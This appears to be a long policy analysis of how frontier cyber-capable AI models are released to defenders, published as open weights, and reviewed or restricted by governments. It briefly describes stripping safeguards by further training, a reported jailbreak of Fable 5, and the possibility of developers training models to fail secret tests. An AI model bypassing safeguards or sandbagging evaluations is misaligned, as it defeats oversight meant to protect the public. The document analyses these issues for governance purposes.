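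OpenAI has published less detail about who gets access. Its August announcement lists identity checks, monitoring, approved uses and legal declarations as controls, but not the evidence an applicant must provide. Security companies that want to build Daybreak into their products submit a form, and OpenAI contacts them if it considers their work "a good fit".

### How much defenders have gained

Both companies have reported large numbers of flaws. According to Anthropic, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious or critical flaws by early June. Some participants later reported at least 129,000 verified flaws for April to July. But unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) points out that the participants counted these themselves and that Anthropic published neither their severity nor the share fixed.

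According to the same article, the consultancy Booz Allen reported that a single analyst using Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. This is one participant's account of its own work.

GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, classed them as high severity, so the figure has some confirmation from outside OpenAI. OpenAI also used the model on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, and prepared patches for 948 potential issues. The search cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That is about $1,270 per issue, which many criminal groups could afford if they had the model.

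Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, warned that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. Finding flaws doesn't protect anyone until they are fixed, and a long list of unfixed flaws would be valuable to any attacker who stole it.

### What people outside the list lose

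Giving a few defenders access first is easiest to justify for widely used software. If a Linux maintainer gets early access and fixes a flaw, every hospital or water company that installs the update benefits, even if it never has access to the model itself. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other developers to have similarly capable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. On that estimate, the defenders' head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027.

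Outsiders don't get this benefit for software they wrote themselves. Microsoft won't fix a patient database that a regional hospital built, and the hospital would hardly have met the June standard, which was that an attack could affect 100 million people. Attackers can also study an update to find the flaw it fixes, then target whoever hasn't installed it.

When Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations, it thought that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The October programme is open to many more, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offer credits to defenders who can't afford the models. Outsiders can also hire an approved security firm. But under OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), only the approved firm can use the model directly, so the firm's customers depend on its services.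 Approving one security company before its rival therefore affects competition as well as safety, which is presumably why Axios called the two developers "kingmakers".

A European electricity company that wanted Specialized Access to test its own grid would have to go through a review in which the US government takes part. The US government may have good reasons to examine such requests, but the published procedure gives the company's own government no equivalent role.

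Some researchers who use Daybreak Blue for defensive work told TechCrunch that its limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can take an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. OpenAI's test results give the complaint some support, since Blue users got answers to almost none of the advanced requests. The complaint is weaker if open-weight models are far behind the restricted ones, because the restrictions then still keep the best tools from most attackers.

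Researchers who aren't on the access list also can't repeat the companies' tests, as GPT-2's critics couldn't in 2019. METR and the UK AI Security Institute examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, so Anthropic wasn't the only one to assess it. But independent verification of GPT-6 Cyber's results was limited when OpenAI released the model.

A short head start for the maintainers of widely used software seems justified despite these drawbacks, because their repairs protect people who don't have access to the model. The case for a head start is weaker for an approved bank or security company that keeps most of the benefit to itself. It also gets weaker with each month that a capable defender waits for approval, since attackers may get a comparable model in the meantime.

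## Who decides whether model weights are published, and on what evidence?

The developer decides whether to publish a model's weights, and most of the evidence comes from its own tests. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025 after trying to make the model dangerous. A year later, the Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after a two-week delay for safety tests with security partners. Both companies involved outsiders but made the decision themselves.

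### What a developer gives up and what others gain

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't suspend their copies, watch them for misuse or block dangerous requests. Anyone who has a copy can remove its safeguards with a little further training.

According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a skilled team can strip out a model's safeguards and upload the altered version, which people without technical skills can then use. The framework also describes how users can weaken the safeguards by accident when they train a model further on harmless data. If the developer later finds a flaw, the correction reaches only those who choose to install it. The consultancy Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in open release.

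The benefits of open weights also come from the developer's loss of control. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally. A hospital can run the model on its own premises without sending patient data to a supplier, and a small language community can train it in a language that large developers neglect. Any company can host the model, so customers depend less on a few American firms.

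Open models can also be cheap. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 60 on a general index of AI ability at $0.68 per task, compared with 63 at $2.34 per task for Claude Opus 5.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows why defenders may want a model they control. When the company investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on leading American models prevented them from helping, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

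These benefits don't reach everyone, because GLM-5.3, like Llama 3.1, needs expensive hardware. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum for running the model at 217 gigabytes, which requires heavily compressing the weights. The expense also keeps out some amateur attackers, but anyone with enough money can rent the hardware.

### Marginal risk depends on the comparison

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. If a new model only matches tools that anyone can download, withholding it protects nobody. But the estimate of marginal risk depends on which tools the developer compares the model with.

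Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 on the hacking test ExploitBench show how much this choice matters.

| Comparison model | Its weights | Its score | GLM-5.3's score of 54.4 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24.4 | 30.0 points higher |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32.2 | 22.2 points higher |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 76.5 | 22.1 points lower |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 78.0 | 23.6 points lower |

GLM-5.3 gives attackers a much better tool than Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, but adds nothing compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison with Sol holds only if attackers can use its full ability, and the public version completes almost no advanced hacking requests. Kimi K3 is therefore the better baseline for someone without approved access to Sol.

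The marginal risk also depends on the attacker, since a state with its own hacking teams has other options. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that before running any tests, developers describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would make it harder to choose a convenient comparison after seeing the scores.

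Small increases can also add up. Suppose a developer may publish any model that scores no more than 5 points above the best open one, which now scores 40. Three releases of 5 points each can raise the best score to 55, although the rule would have barred a direct jump from 40 to 55. A limit on total ability would prevent this, but someone has to set it before models reach that level.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

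OpenAI hadn't published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. For gpt-oss, it wanted to know what a capable attacker could turn the model into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff played the role of this attacker. The attacker was assumed to be a team with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

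First, they rewarded the model for answering harmful requests until it refused almost none of them, while its general abilities stayed about the same. They then trained it to answer biology questions with a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises.

The biology training worked better. The altered model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but did worse on the company's other biology tests. In separate tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open model that also had a browser.

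The hacking exercises hardly improved the model's performance. The altered model scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test, and no model broke into the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" threshold in both areas, so it judged that even a maliciously altered gpt-oss posed limited danger.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of them already did about as well as gpt-oss before the malicious training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier.

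The team didn't give the rival open models the same malicious training, so the study's comparison exaggerates what gpt-oss adds. But the team used fairly little training data and simple tools, so the study may understate what a better-equipped attacker could do with the model. Attackers can also apply new methods to the same weights years later.

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed OpenAI's methods. They saw an early draft and unpublished details, had an hour to question the team and made 22 recommendations. In response, OpenAI added a new test of debugging laboratory procedures and replaced an outdated virology test, among other changes. It didn't adopt three of the recommendations marked as highly urgent, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The reviewers could improve the evidence, but OpenAI's leadership decided whether to release the models.

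Shortly before the release, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) objected in *Beyond the Binary* that OpenAI was voluntarily testing the model against its own framework, with no external oversight. The later review only partly answers this objection, because OpenAI still chose the threshold and the comparison models. Even so, the review's evidence was better than a count of how often the model refuses harmful requests, which is of little use when anyone can remove the refusals.

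### Two weeks between GLM-5.3 and its weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at hacking than the company expected. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

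Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access through its own services and published the weights on 28 August. It had added safeguards against malicious requests, but acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after publication. The safeguards therefore work mainly against malicious users who don't modify the model.

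The delay could still have been useful, because it gave partners time to look for flaws in important software and start fixing them, and it let Z.ai change its mind if the tests went badly. By Z.ai's own count, its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects by the day of the announcement.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model solved 84.5% of the tasks on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, slightly more than Fable 5 or Sol. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws, it solved 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, compared with 293 for Sol. But the card gives no findings from the partners and no results for a version with its safeguards removed. Outsiders also can't tell what result would have made Z.ai withhold the weights.

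The card also shows that tests of a model as released can miss what further training would add. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had already published, so its gains, including an ExploitBench score more than twice as high, came entirely from further training. OpenAI's team barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability, but Z.ai's result shows that a developer with enough skill and resources can improve an existing model much more.

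Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The warning may be right even though OpenAI competes with Z.ai.

DeepLearning.AI thought the threat might be smaller than the alarm suggested. It pointed to a joint test by the American and British AI institutes, in which Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on a target in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average. This result is reassuring about Kimi K3 but less so about GLM-5.3, which scored 22 points higher than Kimi K3 on the same benchmark in Z.ai's tests.

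### What a 30-day hold can gain

Developers can achieve only so much by delaying the release of closed models, because open models are not far behind. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

Suppose a developer finishes a closed model on day 0, gives trusted defenders access at once, and holds the public release for 30 days. Assume also that, without a hold, an equally capable open model would follow the closed one after four or seven 30-day months.

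| | No hold | 30-day hold, open developers work independently | 30-day hold, open developers learn from the released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders get the closed model | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| The public gets the closed model | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Equal open model, four-month lag | Day 120 | Day 120 | Day 150 |
| Equal open model, seven-month lag | Day 210 | Day 210 | Day 240 |

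The hold keeps the public, including attackers, from using the closed model for 30 days. It delays the open model only if that model's developers need public access to the closed one, for instance to train on its answers.

Suppose a defender finds a flaw on day 5 and needs 40 days to get the repair to most users. They get it on day 45, which is 15 days after the closed model becomes public and 75 days before the open model is released on day 120. Attackers could use the closed model to exploit the flaw during those 15 days, unless its safeguards block them. If the defender finds a similar flaw on day 100, most users won't have the repair until day 140, and a 30-day hold on the closed model can't protect them in the meantime.

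The lag also varies by task. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than three months after Fable 5. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 at finding flaws but much lower at exploiting them. These were Z.ai's own tests, and equal scores don't guarantee equal usefulness in a real attack.

Holding back a closed model can make open models appear to be catching up, even though no developer has moved faster. If the public gets the closed model on day 30 instead of day 0, and the open model still arrives on day 120, the lag between the two releases shrinks from 120 days to 90.

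### What the EU and the United States exempt

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on their models. To qualify, developers must let anyone use, change and share the model, and they must publish its weights and information about its design. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

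The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk. Its developer then has to test the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, as the developer of a closed model would. The Act presumes this risk above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, but this threshold can miss a dangerous model. GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion of its weights for each token, which is a word or part of a word. By the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, a model with that many active weights reaches the threshold only after training on about 42 trillion tokens.

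The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as a systemic risk. Designating an open model after its weights are published would have little effect on who gets them.

In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government in July 2024 to monitor open models instead of restricting them. It didn't think the evidence justified restrictions, but it wanted the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. Zhang notes that governments still have no clear procedure for moving from monitoring to restriction.

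President Trump's administration has since arranged a voluntary review of advanced models. In August 2026, three unnamed people told POLITICO that the review would leave out open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Nine days later, Axios reported that the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models.

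The EU withdraws its exemption, at least in principle, when a model becomes dangerous enough. The reported American exemption depends on the form of release. If the White House kept it, a developer could avoid the review by publishing a model's weights, which it can't reverse. A blanket exemption made some sense while open models were clearly less capable, but GLM-5.3's results weaken the argument for one.

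### Hosting platforms as a point of control

Most people get open models from a few platforms, such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope. A platform can remove a model, limit downloads to approved users or scan files for hidden threats. Platforms are therefore among the few places where someone can still intervene after a developer publishes the weights.

Hugging Face can delete a model from its site, but it can't delete the copies on users' own computers. One snapshot of GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page shows 410,074 downloads in a month, three versions that users had trained further and 37 compressed ones. To remove the model from the site completely, Hugging Face would have to find these altered versions as well as delete the original. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions on use often disappear when people upload altered versions of a model.

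Nvidia gained an interest in these decisions in September 2026, when it confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The Next Web reported that Nvidia promised to leave the platform open. Nvidia sells the chips that many people use to run open models, so it profits when more people download those models. This gives it a reason to keep its promise, but also to delay removing a popular model that turns out to be dangerous.

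Companies that host models for customers are a second point of control. Few people own enough hardware to run GLM-5.3, so many will use it through a host. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that the model's licence requires some of these hosts to have a safety review by Z.ai once their revenue passes a threshold. Hosts that want to keep their customers have a reason to comply, but a criminal group has no such reason if it runs the model on its own servers.

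The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has a standard MIT licence without this condition. By 2 September, people had downloaded it 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the full model, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Licence terms are also hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it.

### Would tiered release work?

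Several researchers want to replace the choice between open and closed release with tiers. Tse and colleagues propose three zones, under which a developer would publish the weights of a green model, restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and hold back a red one. The developer would choose the zone by weighing where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what an attacker could train it to do, and how well society could cope.

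The proposal rightly considers what the model could become after release. But it sets no numerical limits for combining the four factors, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. The last factor is especially difficult because everyone can download the same file, and a country with strong cyber defences might cope with a model that would do serious damage elsewhere.

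GLM-5.3 fits the yellow zone, and Tse and colleagues use it as an example of staged release. But staged release only delays the danger if the developer will publish the weights whatever the tests find. Developers should therefore state in advance which test results would make them withhold the weights. Z.ai does not do this in its model card.

Tse and colleagues also base the strictness of a review on how an open model compares with the best closed models. They recommend the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for a model that surpasses them, but only standard tests and shared guidance for one that equals them. This made more sense when the public could use the best closed models. An open model equal to GPT-6 Astra would give everyone hacking skills that OpenAI restricts to approved users. Tse and colleagues' red lines might still stop the release, but equality with a restricted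 model is a poor reason for a lighter review.

Another option is to let only approved researchers download the weights, but the risk of a leak grows with every recipient. Suppose 200 organisations receive a model and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it within a year. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup>, or about 63%, and one leak is enough to make the model public. Özcan and colleagues also suggest environments in which researchers can study a model without receiving its weights. This is safer, but researchers lose some of the independence and local control that make open weights attractive.

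Independent certification, which Toh and Jain recommend, would stop developers from grading their own models. But certification wouldn't bind a developer that refused to take part, and if that developer published its weights, the others' restraint could become much less effective. A developer can still test a maliciously trained version of its model before publication, as OpenAI did, without waiting for its competitors to agree.

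## Can a government delay or stop a release?

Governments can delay or stop the release of an AI model, but their powers differ widely. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about exports, and within hours the company had switched off Claude Fable 5 for all users worldwide. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that made government review of new models voluntary for developers. The European Commission can restrict a model under the AI Act, and China requires many services to file with a regulator before launch, while Britain depends on developers' cooperation.

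A company faces a penalty for defying a legal power but not for resisting informal pressure. Informal pressure works because the company wants something from the government, such as a contract, early warning of new rules or a regulator's goodwill. A request is also harder to refuse when the official making it could use a legal power instead.

| Government | Legal power over a release | Informal pressure |
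|---|---|---|
| United States | Export controls, which the Commerce Department used against two Anthropic models in June 2026 | Voluntary testing, and requests about who sees a model first |
| European Union | The Commission can make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Talks with the AI Office before any formal step |
| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier models | UK AISI asks developers for early access |
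| China | Providers must file many public AI services before launch | Officials can ask for changes while they examine a filing |

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the official text of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. Much of the order concerns the defence of existing computer systems. In Section 3, which covers new AI models, Trump gave three departments 60 days to develop a secret test and a voluntary review. The departments are the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA, an intelligence agency) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA, its cybersecurity agency).

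The test measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials set a threshold, and a model that reaches it can become a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others. None of the people consulted can veto the decision. The process is classified, and officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

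A developer therefore can't look up the threshold. An outsider can work out roughly what a model must be able to do to qualify from OpenAI's published definition of "Critical", but the NSA could set its own threshold far above or below that level without the public knowing. The threshold also covers only cybersecurity, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify.

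The voluntary review has three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

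The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, but news reports often describe them as a period before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* and TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* both leave out the partners when describing the period. If a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have access from 1 September, 61 days before the public launch. But the order sets no minimum gap between the two releases, so the developer could also release the model to the public a day after the partners get it. If the developer planned no partner stage, the wording would give no date to count back from.

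Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. Under the order, the government would help choose the partners who get early access, so a security company that wanted it might have to satisfy both Anthropic and the government.

The order gives officials no power to reject a model that does badly in the tests. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section can be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what agencies can do under Section 3, and Section 5 preserves their powers under other laws. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't sue the government for violating Section 3(c).

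Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between the draft and the final order. The final order cut the government's maximum access period from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and gave the Commerce Secretary a formal role in the consultations. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won the delay but "lost the war", because the rest was practically the same.

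The shorter period helps developers more than it helps the testers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, lists three possible gaps in the order: the review might be too short to identify the risks, major developers might decline to take part, and officials might define covered models too narrowly. Since the definition is classified, Congress can't publicly debate whether it is too narrow.

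### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House wouldn't disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials invited companies to a briefing on 4 August.

A White House official told Axios that the government wouldn't necessarily publish a document just because it was unclassified, according to *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a report on the Axios story by the Croatian news site tportal. The government would share the criteria for covered models and the testing method only with developers and researchers who needed them. The framework was also meant to set terms for confidentiality, cybersecurity and trade secret protection while the government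 has a model.

The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret. If developers had the exact tasks, they could train their models to do badly on them, and a list of the hacking skills that most worry the NSA would interest attackers. Neither reason applies to procedural rules, such as how long officials have to reply or whether a developer can contest a designation, so the government could publish those rules and keep the tests classified.

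Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. If so, little in it would have surprised the largest developers. A company that missed the briefing would have to decide whether to join the scheme without reading its terms. A coalition of groups from the left and right has campaigned for the framework's publication.

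The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covered. There was no public sign of it by early December.

### Why Fable 5 went offline in June

Anthropic launched Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff.

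The order formally restricted only foreign users and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

The Commerce Department issued the order in a letter signed by its secretary, Howard Lutnick. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identifies it as an "is informed" letter. The department can use such a letter to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without writing a rule for the whole industry. Under export law, giving a foreign person inside the United States access to controlled technology can also count as an export. Anthropic would have needed a licence before any foreign national could use the models again.

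The restriction also covered people who used the model without logging in to Claude. An American company that had built Fable 5 into its own software, for example, would have had to keep foreign staff and contractors from using the model there. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model on national security grounds.

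Lutnick's letter cited two legal provisions, and neither fits the case easily. The first covers exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the order covered foreign nationals from every country, and that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. This seems closer, but Tech Policy Press considers the government's authority over AI models unsettled, although the export rules look broad enough at first glance. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the episode didn't establish how far the authority goes.

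The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's security team had alerted the White House. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) adds that Amazon reportedly described how the jailbreak gave access to Mythos 5, and that the White House worried about China getting access. A good enough jailbreak of Fable 5 would give anyone the abilities that Anthropic reserved for approved users of Mythos 5.

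Anthropic disputed that this jailbreak was good enough. It had reviewed a demonstration and a report that it believed was the basis of the order. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration, the model found a few minor, already known flaws, and Anthropic confirmed that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and nobody had found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

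Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This argument is persuasive if Anthropic's description of the evidence is complete, because no developer's safeguards are impossible to bypass. But Anthropic was guessing at part of the government's case, and the government didn't publish its own account, so outsiders can't tell whether officials overreacted to a minor finding or knew about something worse.

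The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a defined group of trusted partners. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick told the company that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress". On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 was back the next day.

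Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by the German broadcaster DW. The licence requirement, imposed by law, led the company to make promises that no statute or published rule had required.

Lutnick's department acted without a review by other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, confirmed this to a House committee in July and said that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). Skipping the review allowed the department to decide within days of the launch, but it also allowed a single department to take a product away from users around the world without officials at other agencies first checking its reasoning.

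Anthropic was in a wider conflict with the administration at the time. It had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reports that Anthropic had filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation. In the same article, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation accepted that the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations but wanted such decisions protected from "impulse and political favoritism". Nothing made public shows that the suspension was retaliation, and Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Fable 5 would return to general release as soon as possible. But without published criteria, the government can't easily prove that it would have treated another company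 the same way.

### Is the voluntary review a licence in practice?

Conner calls the American system "de facto" licensing, meaning that developers need permission in practice even though no law requires it. Part of the argument for this view comes from the order itself. The law firm Ropes & Gray observes that voluntary schemes with broad participation tend to become a standard of care, the level of caution that people expect from a responsible company. A developer that stays out may then face informal pressure and damage to its reputation. Because the criteria are classified, a developer may also have to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered.

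The trusted-partner stage could add to the pressure on developers to take part. If large customers want early access and the government helps choose who gets it, those customers have a reason to prefer a developer that participates.

The events of June are stronger evidence. A developer that saw the Fable 5 suspension knows that the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a Friday evening without explaining its concern. Thirty days of voluntary testing may look like an easy way to avoid that. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 became partly available again, OpenAI limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration, although no public order required it to do so.

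Five Democratic senators raised both cases in a letter of 3 August, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns but called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They asked six senior officials nine sets of questions and wanted answers within 30 days. Several concern the boundary between legal power and informal pressure:

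- Which officials decide on restrictions, and under which laws?
- How does the government distinguish an isolated jailbreak or a flaw that developers can repair from a capability that is too dangerous to release?
- Can a company see the evidence, reply to it and appeal?
- Have officials asked developers to change a model while holding out the prospect of export controls if they refuse, and do they keep records of such requests?

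The last question is the most relevant to the argument about licensing. If officials can get a developer to change its model by mentioning export controls, the developer needs their permission, whatever the order says about preclearance. The senators asked what authority the administration would have to do this, but didn't allege that it had done so.

They also argued that sudden restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. They cited a Chinese laboratory under US trade restrictions, whose share price roughly doubled after the suspension of Fable 5. Share prices can rise for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that customers were switching. Their underlying concern is more convincing, because a hospital or bank that builds a system around a model needs to know that the model will remain available.

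The administration denies that it runs a licensing system. The order rules out mandatory preclearance, and its opening section promises not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The Business Software Alliance, which represents large software companies, welcomed the voluntary approach. Trump has since moved further in this direction. In September he presented an accord with six technology companies as "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). When officials met the signatories on 3 December, the White House announced milestones for the companies' own controls, auditors and boards, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but none that gave the government a say in releases.

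The administration is right that, under the text of the order, no developer breaks the law by releasing a covered model without a review, and the NSA's designation by itself doesn't prohibit anything. But, as critics say, a company can't judge its risk from the text alone. A large American developer with a model that is good at hacking also has to allow for export controls, which the government has already imposed with immediate effect and without published criteria. For such a company, the review probably works much like a licence. It probably works less like one for a small developer far below the threshold or, if the White House keeps the exemption reported in August, for a developer of open-weight models.

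The clearest test would come if a developer declined a review and launched a model that the NSA considered covered. If the Commerce Department did not respond and the developer suffered no consequences, it would be hard to keep calling the system a licence.

### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, was already testing unreleased models before Trump signed the order. In the spring of 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to their models before public release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

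The centre looks for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, so it covers dangers that the NSA's threshold leaves out. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the new agreements allow tests in classified settings and that developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards. Testers can use these versions to learn what an attacker could do after a successful jailbreak.

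CAISI can't stop a release. It has no statutory basis, so its access to models depends on its agreements with developers. Lawmakers have drafted bills to establish it in law, but Congress had passed none of them by the time of the new agreements. If a developer withdrew, the centre would have no power of its own to demand the model. The administration could also close or redirect the centre if it lost interest, much as it renamed the centre in 2025 and dropped "safety" from the title.

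The appointment of its director shows how exposed the centre is to politics. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country for the job but lost it four days after he started, and Chris Fall replaced him. The *Washington Post* reported that White House officials were concerned about Burns's ties to Anthropic. A regulator has some reason to worry when its chief tester has worked for the companies it tests, but few people outside those companies have comparable experience, and Burns had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job.

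The agreements still give the government some influence. If CAISI finds a serious flaw two weeks before a launch, the developer has a strong reason to fix it, because the developer would otherwise be releasing a model that officials knew was dangerous. Testing doesn't protect a developer from later action, however. The US government took part in testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and the Commerce Department restricted the model three days after the launch.

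It isn't clear how CAISI's work fits with the NSA's. The order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role in the benchmarking, although CAISI, which is part of the department, already has agreements with developers and a record of evaluating models. Both agencies could test the same model for hacking skills, with one set of results classified.

### Washington asks to test before Britain

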